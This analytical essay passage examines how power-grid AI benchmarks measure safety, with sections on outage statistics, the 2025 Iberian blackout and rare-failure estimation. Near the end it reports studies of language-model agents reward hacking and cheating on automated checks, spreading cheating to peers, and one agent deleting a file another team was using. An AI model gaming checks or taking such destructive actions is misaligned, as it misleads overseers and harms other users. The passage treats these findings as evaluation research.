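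Challenge 3 was stricter than L2RPN in one respect, because it required the network to stay connected after any listed outage. Splitting the city's substation, as in the early corridor example, would break such a rule.

### Safety limits for learning agents

Two newer benchmarks built on Grid2Op keep the simulated weeks of L2RPN and add explicit limits on unsafe events. In RL2Grid (2025), a single agent controls the whole grid. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several agents, each controlling one area, because real grids have several operators. RTE researchers worked on both.

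MARL2Grid-TR has grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. Depending on the task, agents either switch lines and regroup substations or change the output of power plants and batteries. All three grids have planned maintenance, and the two larger ones also support an opponent that disconnects lines without warning. On the 14-substation grid, lines go out of service only through maintenance, overloads or the agents' own actions.

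Each task also comes in two versions with a safety limit:

- The supply limit counts steps on which production falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes isolated. The allowed total is zero.
- The overload limit adds up the overloaded lines at every step, plus the lines that trip. The allowed total is a fixed number, apparently 50 in the published tests.

The training method turns a limit into a penalty whose size changes as the agents learn. They try to maximise

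reward − λ × (cost − allowed cost),

where the cost is the expected count of unsafe events. When the agents exceed the limit, the program raises λ, so that violations hurt more. When they stay within it, the program lowers λ and the reward matters more again. This spares the designers from having to guess a fixed price for each violation, as the Grid Optimization Competition had to.

But the limit applies to an expected total, which has the same weakness as the average in Challenge 1. If an agent has no overloads in nine months and 400 in the tenth, its monthly average is 40, which is within a limit of 50. Training also discounts later events by 1 percent per step, so a violation one day ahead counts about 6 percent as much as an immediate one.

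Marchesini and colleagues used two years of test data to measure average survival, the share of a run's steps during which the grid stays up. PPO is a learning method that several L2RPN teams used. Here it trains one agent that sees the whole grid. MAPPO is the multi-agent version of PPO, and QPLEX and MASAC are other multi-agent methods.

| Agent | 14 substations, topology actions | 118 substations, plants and batteries |
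|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Reconnects lines only | — | 34% |
| QPLEX | 4% | — |
| MASAC | — | 25% |
| PPO | 38% | 67% |
| MAPPO | 79% | 58% |
| MAPPO with supply limit | 19% | — |
| MAPPO with overload limit | 4% | — |
| PPO with supply limit | 4% | — |
| PPO with overload limit | 1% | — |

MAPPO's survival was close to zero with topology actions on the 118-substation grid, where the single-agent PPO in RL2Grid had also failed. An activation threshold, which helped most L2RPN agents, cut average survival on the small grid to about 20 percent. Marchesini and colleagues think the threshold gave the agents too few chances to practise coordinated changes.

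The safety limits made the agents much worse at keeping the grid running, but Marchesini and colleagues call the agents' compliance with the limits promising. One possible reason the agents complied is that a blackout ends the count. Under the overload limit, MAPPO kept the grid up for 4 percent of a 28-day run, or about 27 hours, which leaves little time for 50 overloads to occur. Dividing the count by the number of steps survived would correct for the shorter runs. The supply limit is harder to interpret, because isolating part of the grid or failing to meet demand also ends the run.

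These tests also had no opponent, because Marchesini and colleagues ran the versions with safety limits only on the small grid. The tests therefore don't show whether a limit on overloads would better prepare an agent for a sudden outage.

The reward for the plant-and-battery task averages over lines instead of outages, and equals 1 minus the average loading of all connected lines. If all 186 lines of the large grid have a loading of 0.3, the agents earn 0.700 for that step. If one of those lines rises to 1.6 and is about to trip, they earn 0.693. Once it trips, it no longer counts in the average, so the reward may recover slightly while the grid becomes less secure. The agents lose all later rewards if a blackout follows, but the overload itself barely lowers the reward.

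Average survival, like the 2020 score, does not show how many runs ended in a blackout. Marchesini and colleagues call for evaluations that go beyond it to include explicit N-1 security and tests of rare but critical contingencies.

### Results from five test weeks

Small test sets make such averages even harder to interpret. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) trained an agent that predicts how much each action would reduce the highest line loading and chooses among the most promising ones. They tested it on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations, using five unseen weeks for each. They describe an opponent only for the largest grid, where it can disconnect up to three lines at once, one in each area. They report average reward, average steps survived and computing time, without any measure of spread.

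On the smallest grid, the agent completed all five weeks. An agent that fails in 45 percent of weeks would complete all five about one time in twenty.

On the 36-substation grid, the agent survived for an average of 1,774 of 2,017 steps. An agent could get that average by completing four weeks and losing the grid on the third day of the fifth, or by losing it early on the seventh day of every week, and an operator would regard these as very different agents.

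Dogoulis and Cordy report that, on the largest grid, their agent survived an average of 435 steps, 284 percent more than the 113 averaged by an agent trained with PPO alone. Even their agent therefore typically lost the grid within two days. A third agent, adapted from a winning 2023 entry and restricted to topology actions, averaged 718 steps. Given their total steps, neither of the two stronger agents can have completed more than one of the five weeks. Their totals differ by 1,411 steps, which is less than one week, so one lucky week could account for the entire difference.

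Dogoulis and Cordy do not report how many attacks each agent faced, a number that varied widely between agents in the 2026 challenge. Listing the five survival times and the attacks that occurred in each week would take only a few lines.

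## Outages and blackouts the simulators leave out

Every outage in these tests was programmed or put on a list. Official statistics show that real outages are rarer, last longer and sometimes hit hundreds of lines together. The blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025 also had a cause that no L2RPN edition simulates.

### How often lines fail, and for how long

In 2024 the Nordic and Baltic countries had 108 faults on 23,253 kilometres of overhead line at 380 to 420 kilovolts, according to *HVAC Nordic and Baltic Grid Disturbance Statistics 2024* (2025) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. That is 0.46 faults per 100 kilometres for the year, so a line of that length has a fault about once every two years. Three of the 108 faults were permanent, meaning the line needed repair before it could return to service. Lines at 100 to 150 kilovolts had three and a half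 times as many faults per kilometre, and 99 of their 582 faults were permanent.

NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards in North America, lists hourly failure rates for 13 groups of causes in its *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). The rates add up to 0.70 events per hour, or about 6,100 a year, on a network of roughly 30,000 circuits and 5,800 transformers. If each event took out one piece of equipment, each piece would fail about once in six years. The average event lasts about 35 hours, but durations range by cause from 12 hours for lightning to 99 hours for failed substation equipment.

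The table sets these figures beside the 2020 robustness track.

| | 2020 robustness track | North American grid |
|---|---|---|
| What can fail | 10 of 59 lines | Everything |
| Failures per year, for each line that can fail | 36.5 | About 0.17 |
| Average outage | 4 hours | About 35 hours |
| Share of time out of service | 1.7% | 0.28% |

A line on the opponent's list failed about 200 times as often as a real line. The 2026 schedule works out to almost the same rate, with 37 attacks per year on each of 22 lines.

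The last row differs from the others. NERC's 0.28 percent applies to circuits above 200 kilovolts and includes some outages that operators ordered. At that rate, a grid of 59 lines would have 0.17 lines out on average. The 2020 opponent kept one line out for four hours a day, which also averages 0.17. So the competition had a realistic amount of outage time, but it came from many short outages on ten lines instead of a few long ones anywhere on the grid.

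The length of an outage matters for an agent that relies on repair. A four-hour outage that starts at midnight ends before the morning peak, while a 35-hour outage includes at least one evening peak. An agent may cope with the first few hours and still fail to keep a weakened grid running for a day and a half.

Raising the failure rate was still necessary, because at the North American rate the 24 test weeks would have contained four or five outages instead of about 168.

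Real failures also have different causes from simulated ones. The opponents of 2020, 2021 and 2026 favoured heavily loaded lines, but weather, lightning and failed equipment account for more than half of NERC's events. The rarest category, "power system condition", covers causes such as overloads and abnormal voltage. It accounts for little more than 1 percent of events but includes the most severe single event, on a scale based on how much equipment fails and at what voltage.

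### When a storm takes out hundreds of lines

A single failure seldom affects customers, and most disturbances are single failures, so the N-1 rule suits the grid well. On Norway's 420-kilovolt grid, only six of the 152 disturbances in 2025 interrupted anyone's supply, according to Statnett, the national operator. The Nordic and Baltic statistics for 2024 list 1,249 faults in 1,176 disturbances, so at least 94 percent involved just one fault.

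Most of the damage, however, occurs on a few exceptional days. Extreme weather in early February 2024 caused nearly 90 percent of Norway's undelivered electricity for the year, which was almost three quarters of the total for all eight Nordic and Baltic countries.

NERC identified 14 weather events in 2024 that each caused at least 20 outages. The largest was Hurricane Helene, with 431. For 20 hours, equipment in ten states failed at an average of 21 outages per hour, while the usual rate for the whole continent is below one. Fourteen hours after the first failure, 333 circuits and transformers were out. Crews needed more than a week to restore 95 percent of them.

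A storm takes out neighbouring lines, which would otherwise carry a lost line's power, so an agent that handles one loss by shifting power to the next line may have nowhere to shift it. Nothing in L2RPN resembles this. Even in 2026, attacks in different regions overlapped only by coincidence. The rapid attacks in the dual-policy study came closer, but they targeted lines by their loading rather than their location.

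Outages can also share a cause other than weather. Contamination by birds caused 30 outages in one of the 62 large events that NERC found between 2020 and 2024.

### Voltage and the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal and lasted 16 hours in some regions of Spain. It was the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the panel that investigated it.

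Voltage depends on *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A power line's electric field always supplies reactive power, while its magnetic field absorbs more as the current grows. A lightly loaded line therefore supplies more than it absorbs and pushes voltage up, so a grid can be in danger from high voltage even when its lines are loaded well below their limits.

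Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when a plant produced less, it also absorbed less, and voltage rose. If the voltage rose too far, protection equipment disconnected plants. They then stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher. This kind of cascade involves power plants and voltage instead of lines and current.

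The times below come from the panel's briefing and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page final report.

| Time | What happened | What L2RPN simulates |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power electronics in southern Spain caused oscillations, mainly on the peninsula | Nothing |
| 12:19–12:22 | Large areas of the European grid swung against each other | Nothing |
| By 12:32 | Operators had cut exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations but raised voltage | The switching and the new flows |
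| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and voltage climbed | The change in output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, cutting off 355 MW | The loss of a connection, but not this cause |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power near Badajoz disconnected | Nothing |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnected | Nothing |
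| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Nothing |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped | Line trips, but only from overload |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France failed, and the grid collapsed | A blackout, which ends the run |

The competitions could have tested how an agent reroutes power or responds to a change in wind and solar output, but not how it handles the voltage cascade. Grid2Op calculates a steady state every five minutes, meaning the flows and voltages after everything has settled, so it doesn't simulate oscillations or generators falling out of sync. The sequence from the Granada transformer to the collapse took 27 seconds, less than a tenth of one time step. An agent that observed the grid at 12:30 and 12:35 would have seen it only before and after the collapse.

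Grid2Op can simulate several stages of an overload cascade within one step, but shorter steps alone would not have reproduced the blackout in Spain. A power-flow calculation normally takes the voltage at each power plant as given and works out how much reactive power the plant must supply or absorb to hold it. In Spain, many renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, and several large conventional plants provided less voltage support than the rules required. A simulator that assumes plants hold their voltage therefore leaves out the main problem.

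### Warnings that would not have registered

L2RPN agents rely mostly on line loading, which would probably have given no warning of the blackout. The panel lists low line loading among the causes, so an agent that acts only when loading passes a threshold would have had little reason to act. An N-1 check would not have helped either, because the operators' own calculations that morning showed that the grid was N-1 secure, according to the trade site Digital Substation.

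Voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its reference value for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The official scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and the earlier oscillations did not meet any of its criteria. A benchmark that used this scale to penalize violations would therefore not have penalized an agent for high voltage in Spain before the blackout on 28 April 2025.

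Spain also had little voltage margin. It allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while the rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants had protection settings below the required limit and disconnected too early. Operators could have lowered the voltage with *shunt reactors*, which absorb reactive power, but had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pushed voltage down, and had no time to reconnect them.

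The automatic defences failed even though they worked as designed. Engineers had built them mainly for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers is the right response. But if voltage is too high, disconnecting customers can raise it further, because it reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

### The case for a simpler simulator

The organisers, Kelly and colleagues, acknowledged these omissions in their 2020 white paper. They noted that voltage collapse had caused major disturbances around the world, but left voltage to the simulator because controlling it would make the problem much more complex. They said later editions might include it. They also left out protection equipment, which acts within milliseconds.

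Their choice has a practical justification. Baidu's winning agent needed about a million training runs, and few teams could have completed that many if each run had to follow voltages and generators second by second. Kelly and colleagues also describe routing power without overloading lines as the central challenge of running a network. Operators routinely relieve congestion, whereas a voltage cascade across two countries had never happened in Europe before 2025. A five-minute step is not unusual either, since the software that operators use to check for dangerous outages typically runs every five or ten minutes, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies sponsored.

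This is a good defence of L2RPN as a contest in managing congestion. But it is incomplete, because the agent's line switching also affects voltage, even if controlling voltage is someone else's job. The best agents of 2020 reconnected lost lines as soon as they could, which L2RPN generally rewards. On 28 April, reconnecting lines was one of the measures that raised voltage in Spain, although voltage remained within its permitted range afterwards.

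Disconnecting a line can be useful for reasons that L2RPN cannot score. Before a blackout in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025, the operator had disconnected a 400-kilovolt line to limit high voltage at night, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026). In Grid2Op, disconnecting that line would appear only as a change in flows and a loss of backup. The disconnection did not prevent the blackout, which Balkan Green Energy News also attributes to overvoltage.

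A tester could check for such side effects without rebuilding the benchmark. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, reproduced the event on an IEEE test system, and the L2RPN grids derive from the same family of networks. The tester could train an agent in the fast simulator, save a sample of the resulting grid states and run them through a more detailed model. This would catch an agent that routinely leaves voltages close to their limits, and would take a small fraction of the computation needed to train in the detailed model.

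It is harder to know in advance which details to add. The central failure in the 2025 Iberian blackout was in voltage control, but a designer who wanted more realism before then might well have started with frequency and *inertia*, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist sudden changes in speed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* reports the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid in step with the rest of Europe.

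Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, argues that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of what might happen on a grid, and that an AI controller should instead come with a mathematical proof of safety. A proof can cover every outage in a model, including combinations that no tester thought to run. But it holds only as long as the real grid behaves like the model, so Dalrymple also calls for continuous monitoring. The article gives, as one example of a safety requirement, that voltage must never drop below a certain level. In the Iberian blackout, five weeks before the article appeared, the first danger was voltage rising too high. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that the value of a proof depends on choosing the right requirement.

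A good L2RPN score is therefore evidence that an agent can keep line loadings under control as demand changes and, if the agent faced attacks, during short outages of listed lines. It is weak evidence that the agent could handle a storm that takes out a whole corridor, and no evidence that it can keep voltage at safe levels. Two agents could have the same score even if one regularly left the grid within a few kilovolts of the level at which power plants disconnect.

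## What a test score says about the risk of a rare failure

To estimate how many blackouts a year an agent would cause, a tester needs to count failures over enough runs and correct for outages that occur much more often in the test than on a real grid. Even then, the estimate covers only the kinds of outage that the simulator includes.

### Decide how small a risk the test must rule out

If an agent fails in a share p of all weeks and the test weeks are a random sample, the chance of seeing no failure in n test weeks is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test shows no failures, the usual 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5 percent, which is close to 3/n.

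| Result | Observed failure rate | 95 percent limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, no failures (best entries of 2019) | 0% | up to 26% |
| 24 weeks, no failures | 0% | up to 12% |
| 24 weeks, 8 failures (winner of 2021) | 33% | 16 to 55% |
| 208 weeks, 19 failures (2026 controller, final phase) | 9% | 6 to 14% |
| 1,560 weeks, no failures | 0% | up to 0.19% |

An agent with a perfect result over 24 weeks could therefore still fail about six times a year. The last row gives the test length needed to show that an agent causes fewer than one blackout in ten years, or 520 weeks. The test would have to run for 30 simulated years, with outages at their natural rate and no blackout. A single blackout would raise the requirement to about 2,470 weeks.

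A fast agent can complete a test this long in a simulator. The 2026 controller used about 84 seconds of computing time per simulated week, so 1,560 weeks would take it 36 hours. Showing fewer than one blackout in 1,000 years would take a hundred times as long, or about five months. A test with human operators would be far too slow to meet either target.

A ranking may be all a contest needs, and Marot and colleagues found that the leading teams of 2020 kept their order when the test weeks changed. But a stable ranking only shows which agent is better, not whether any of them is safe enough to use. The limits in the table also assume a random sample. The 2020 organisers picked their weeks by hand, so no formula can turn those results into a failure rate for ordinary weeks.

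### Weight each outage by how often it really happens

At the North American rate, a grid of 59 lines would have about ten line outages a year. A test with many more outages reveals more in the same computing time, but the tester then has to convert the failures back to natural conditions:

blackouts per year = Σ r(o, s) × f(o, s).

The sum covers every type of outage o and every grid state s in which it can begin. The real rate r is how many times per year this combination occurs, and f is the agent's conditional failure rate for it. Blackouts that begin without an outage, such as those caused by high demand, need a separate count.

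Suppose that 10 of the 59 lines are critical and that the evening peak lasts four hours a day. A tester cuts lines 400 times, with 100 outages in each of four groups. (The test results here are invented.)

| Line lost | Real outages per year | Blackouts in 100 test outages | Estimated blackouts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical line, evening peak | 0.3 | 20 | 0.060 |
| Critical line, other hours | 1.4 | 2 | 0.028 |
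| Other line, evening peak | 1.4 | 1 | 0.014 |
| Other line, other hours | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 23 of 400 | 0.102 |

The estimate is about one blackout in ten years. Applying the overall test rate of 5.75 percent to ten outages a year would give a blackout every 21 months. This overstates the risk because a quarter of the test outages hit critical lines at the peak, compared with 3 percent of real ones.

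An *importance weight* applies the same correction to each outage separately. An outage's weight is its group's share of real outages divided by that group's share of the test. A blackout in the first group gets a weight of 0.03/0.25 = 0.12, and one in the last group would get 0.69/0.25 = 2.76. Adding the weights of all 23 blackouts and dividing by 400 gives 0.0102 blackouts per outage, or 0.102 per year.

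The most uncertain part of this estimate is the group with no failures. Zero failures in 100 test outages is still consistent with a failure rate of 3 percent. At 6.9 outages a year, that rate would add 0.2 blackouts a year, twice the entire estimate. Reducing this uncertainty to 0.02 blackouts a year would take about 1,000 test outages in that group. A tester who runs only dangerous cases can therefore end up with a poor estimate of the total risk.

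If the test leaves out a type of outage, weighting the results cannot correct for it. The 2020 opponent never cut 49 of the 59 lines. If all lines failed at the same rate, those 49 would account for more than four fifths of real outages.

The real rates are also least certain for the events that matter most. If an agent always fails to prevent a blackout when a storm takes out a whole corridor, and such storms come once in 50 years, they add 0.02 blackouts a year. If they come once in ten years, they add 0.1, as much as everything else in the example. This uncertainty is a serious objection to publishing a single risk figure, but a weaker one to publishing the conditional failure rates, because an operator can combine those with local outage statistics and update the result when the statistics change.

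### Fix the outages before the agent acts

To calculate a weight, the tester must know how likely the test was to produce each outage. In 2020 and 2021, an agent's actions affected which line the opponent cut, but a tester could work out the probabilities from the recorded line loadings and the opponent's published rule. In 2026, an agent could reduce the probability of an attack to zero, which would leave the tester with no result from that attack to weight.

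Suppose the agent in the example starts keeping a line open, which cancels 97 percent of the test outages and leaves 12, three in each group. The open line also weakens the grid and doubles every conditional failure rate. On a real grid, expected blackouts rise from 0.102 to 0.204 a year, or about one every five years. In the test, they fall from 23 to 1.4.

Dividing the weighted blackouts by the 400 scheduled outages gives an estimate that averages 0.006 a year, or one blackout in 160 years. Dividing by the 12 outages that took place gives the right answer on average only if those 12 were typical of their groups, and even then a sample of 12 is nearly useless.

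The 2026 results have the same problem. Even if the full controller had survived all 62 attacks it faced, its rate of failure after an attack could still be as high as 4.7 percent. The version that did not open lines failed after at most 3.6 percent of its attacks. The experiment therefore cannot show whether opening lines made the controller better or worse at surviving an attack.

A tester can avoid this by listing every outage in advance, with its time, line and duration, and applying the list whatever the agent does. If a listed line is already open, the tester records that and moves on to the next outage. Real outages do depend on the operator's actions, since an overloaded line is more likely to fail, but overloads cause very few of them, and the simulator already trips overloaded lines automatically.

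A tester can also copy the simulation at random moments, cut a different line in each copy, and let the agent respond, while the original run continues undisturbed. This measures f directly for the states that the agent creates. Omnes and colleagues did something similar in 2020, but stopped before the agent could react. With 100 moments, 186 lines and two simulated days per copy, the 2026 controller would need about 124 hours of computing time. The copies would still miss failures that require a second outage, unless the tester cuts two lines in some of them.

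### Report exposure and conditional failure separately

Two agents can complete the same share of weeks for very different reasons:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Outages met per test week | 16 | 1 |
| Conditional failure rate | 1% | 15% |
| Weeks completed | 85% | 85% |
| Blackouts per year, at ten outages a year | 0.1 | 1.5 |

On a grid where both met outages at the same natural rate, agent B would cause 15 times as many blackouts.

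Exposure matters in the same way for agents built on language models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

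With these two rates, the overall share of cheats depends heavily on how many agents have a cheating neighbour. If a tenth of them do, about 6 percent of all agents cheat, and if half do, 23 percent cheat. A test of isolated agents would miss most of this cheating. Agents with and without cheating neighbours might also differ in other ways, but Vaid's other experiments also suggest that agents cheat more after seeing others cheat. When the shared record was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, whereas 94 percent did after seeing a cheat that had passed.

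Counting exposure takes almost no extra work, because the simulator already has the information. Avoiding danger is itself a skill, which is the best argument against separating exposure from the failure rate. A driver who stays off icy roads is safer than one who skids and recovers. But someone who knows the real system needs both numbers to judge whether an agent's way of avoiding danger would work outside the test.

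### Compare agents on the same weeks

Some weeks are much harder than others, which can hide a real difference between two agents. In a *paired* comparison, both agents run the same weeks with the same random seeds, and the tester looks only at the weeks that exactly one of them completed.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested their 2026 controller on the same 764 weeks with and without the component that prepares for planned outages. The component raised the number of completed weeks from 689 to 706. With it, the controller completed 23 weeks that it had failed without it, and failed six that it had completed. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only 0.2 percent of the time. If the two totals had come from unrelated sets of weeks, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 12 percent of the time, and equally strong evidence would have required about four times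 as many weeks.

Pairing also shows when a test can't distinguish two agents. The two best agents of 2021 had different outcomes in only two weeks, and each completed one of them, so they tied on survival. For a difference to pass the usual 5 percent threshold, one agent has to complete at least six weeks that the other fails, and fail none that the other completes. If one agent fails in 10 percent of weeks, and a better one avoids half of those failures without adding new ones, a test would need about 120 weeks to include six that only the better agent completes.

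If agents can influence the outages, a paired test needs a fixed list of outages as well as common seeds. The two grids would still be in different states when each outage occurs, but those states result from the agents' decisions, which the test is meant to compare.

The main drawback of pairing is that organisers have to publish results week by week. This reveals which weeks are hard, so the next contest needs new weeks. Pairing also measures only the difference between two agents, both of which might be far too dangerous to use.

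### Search for failures, but keep some random tests

Random testing finds rare failures very slowly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from DeepMind, proposed a faster method. The researchers tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. A typical standing agent, trained for only 300,000 runs, fell once in 110,000 runs.

The agent failed too rarely to provide much data, so the researchers trained a neural network on failures by earlier versions of the agent from the same training, which had failed much more often. The network predicted how dangerous each starting position was. The tester then drew many random positions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted danger.

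| | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Runs to find one failure, standing | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, standing | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues chose dangerous positions more often and corrected for this with importance weights. The saving was smaller than in the search (34-fold instead of about 3,000-fold for the standing agent) because a search can end at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every way of failing.

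The method also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the standing agent, 36 had not failed by the end of random testing, so the test could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they picked using random testing.

All this depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final agent. That is doubtful on power grids, because the skilled agents that Lehna and colleagues studied mostly failed in different ways from the do-nothing agent. A predictor trained on weak grid agents might therefore direct the search to the wrong places. Earlier versions of the final agent would probably be a better guide than the do-nothing agent, but nobody seems to have tested this on a grid.

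*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for testing self-driving cars that combines a learned attacker with importance weights. The surrounding cars follow ordinary driving data most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Training this network is difficult because almost nothing happens in most traffic, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3 percent of all time steps.

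In simulated drives of 400 metres, the car under test crashed about once in 310 drives, compared with once in 6.3 million in normal traffic. The researchers weighted each crash by the probability of that drive in normal traffic divided by its probability in the test, so on average it counted as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash in normal traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30 percent took 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. The researchers also tested a real car on a track, where it reacted to virtual traffic.

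One failed attempt by Feng and colleagues is a warning for anyone designing an opponent for a power grid. When the network trained on data from its own current behaviour, it caused more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low. This can happen when an attacker becomes very good at causing one kind of failure and stops producing others. Feng and colleagues could detect the error because they had also simulated 234 million drives in normal traffic. A tester who needs the method because ordinary testing would take too many simulations usually won't have such a check.

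The best protection against missing failures is to keep a share of ordinary cases in every test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with language models. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted the answers to correct for the alteration. They mixed some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model so that it could still produce every answer the original could. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing.

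Their results also show that a short test can mislead. They gave several models 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the models gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent. Small changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

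For a grid, a tester could let a learned attacker choose half the outages and draw the rest at random from all lines. The random half would limit the weight of any single outage to twice its normal value, but it would also devote half the tests to mostly harmless cases. To calculate the weights, the tester also needs a model of how often each outage really occurs. Without one, the tester can still use the attacker to find weak points for engineers to fix, but cannot measure the risk.

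### Record near misses as well as failures

A result of "no blackout" does not distinguish a grid that stayed far below its limits from one that barely avoided a blackout. A continuous measure of danger uses more of the information in each run, and can sometimes be used to forecast failures that never occurred in the test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made such forecasts for dangerous requests, such as asking how to make a toxic chemical. They measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer. As the number of requests grows, so does the probability for the most dangerous one among them, and it does so in a fairly regular way. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that

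−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

for large n, where c and k come from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q by the same factor.

| Number of requests | Q(n) |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

In this invented example, the exponent falls by a third each time, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. A test of 1,000 requests might well produce no harmful answers yet still support the forecast that one request in 100,000 is quite dangerous.

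Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of failure on any one request among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but simply counting failures would not have produced a forecast.

On a grid, a tester could record the highest line loading after each outage, or how close an overloaded line came to tripping, and extend the trend to rarer outages. This adds little computation because the simulator already calculates these values. But the forecast works only if the rare failures are more extreme versions of the common near misses. A trend in line loading would not have predicted the voltage rise that led to the Iberian blackout. The method for language models likewise assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones.

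### Publish the results behind the average

Suppose one agent scores 76 every week, while another scores 80 in 95 percent of weeks and 0 in the rest. Both average 76. The average over the worst 5 percent of weeks, which financial firms call *expected shortfall*, is 76 for the first agent and 0 for the second. But this measure uses only a small part of the data, about ten weeks out of 208 or roughly one out of 24.

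L2RPN also does not measure the size of a blackout, so losing one village counts the same as losing the whole grid. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, recorded the type of each crash and the difference in speed at impact. A grid test could continue after the first loss of supply and record how much power customers lost, but the simulator would have to model disconnection and recovery, which L2RPN does not model.

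The same question about averages applies to tests of current AI agents. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

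| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

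The models at the bottom of the table cheat so often that a small test can detect it. At the top, GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios could mean that it cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario had a single variant, the 20 percent would be one cheat in five runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to above 70 percent. The gap between Astra and Sol is too small to show which cheats less.

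The average also gives every scenario the same weight. If the agent cheated in 20 percent of runs in one kind of situation and nowhere else, a company where that situation made up half of all tasks would see cheating in 10 percent of them. If it made up one task in a thousand, the company would see cheating in 0.02 percent. Publishing the rate for each scenario would let companies apply their own weights, as an operator could with outages. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train their models on them, which is the strongest reason not to publish full details. But it could publish each scenario's rate, number of runs and general type of situation without releasing the tasks.
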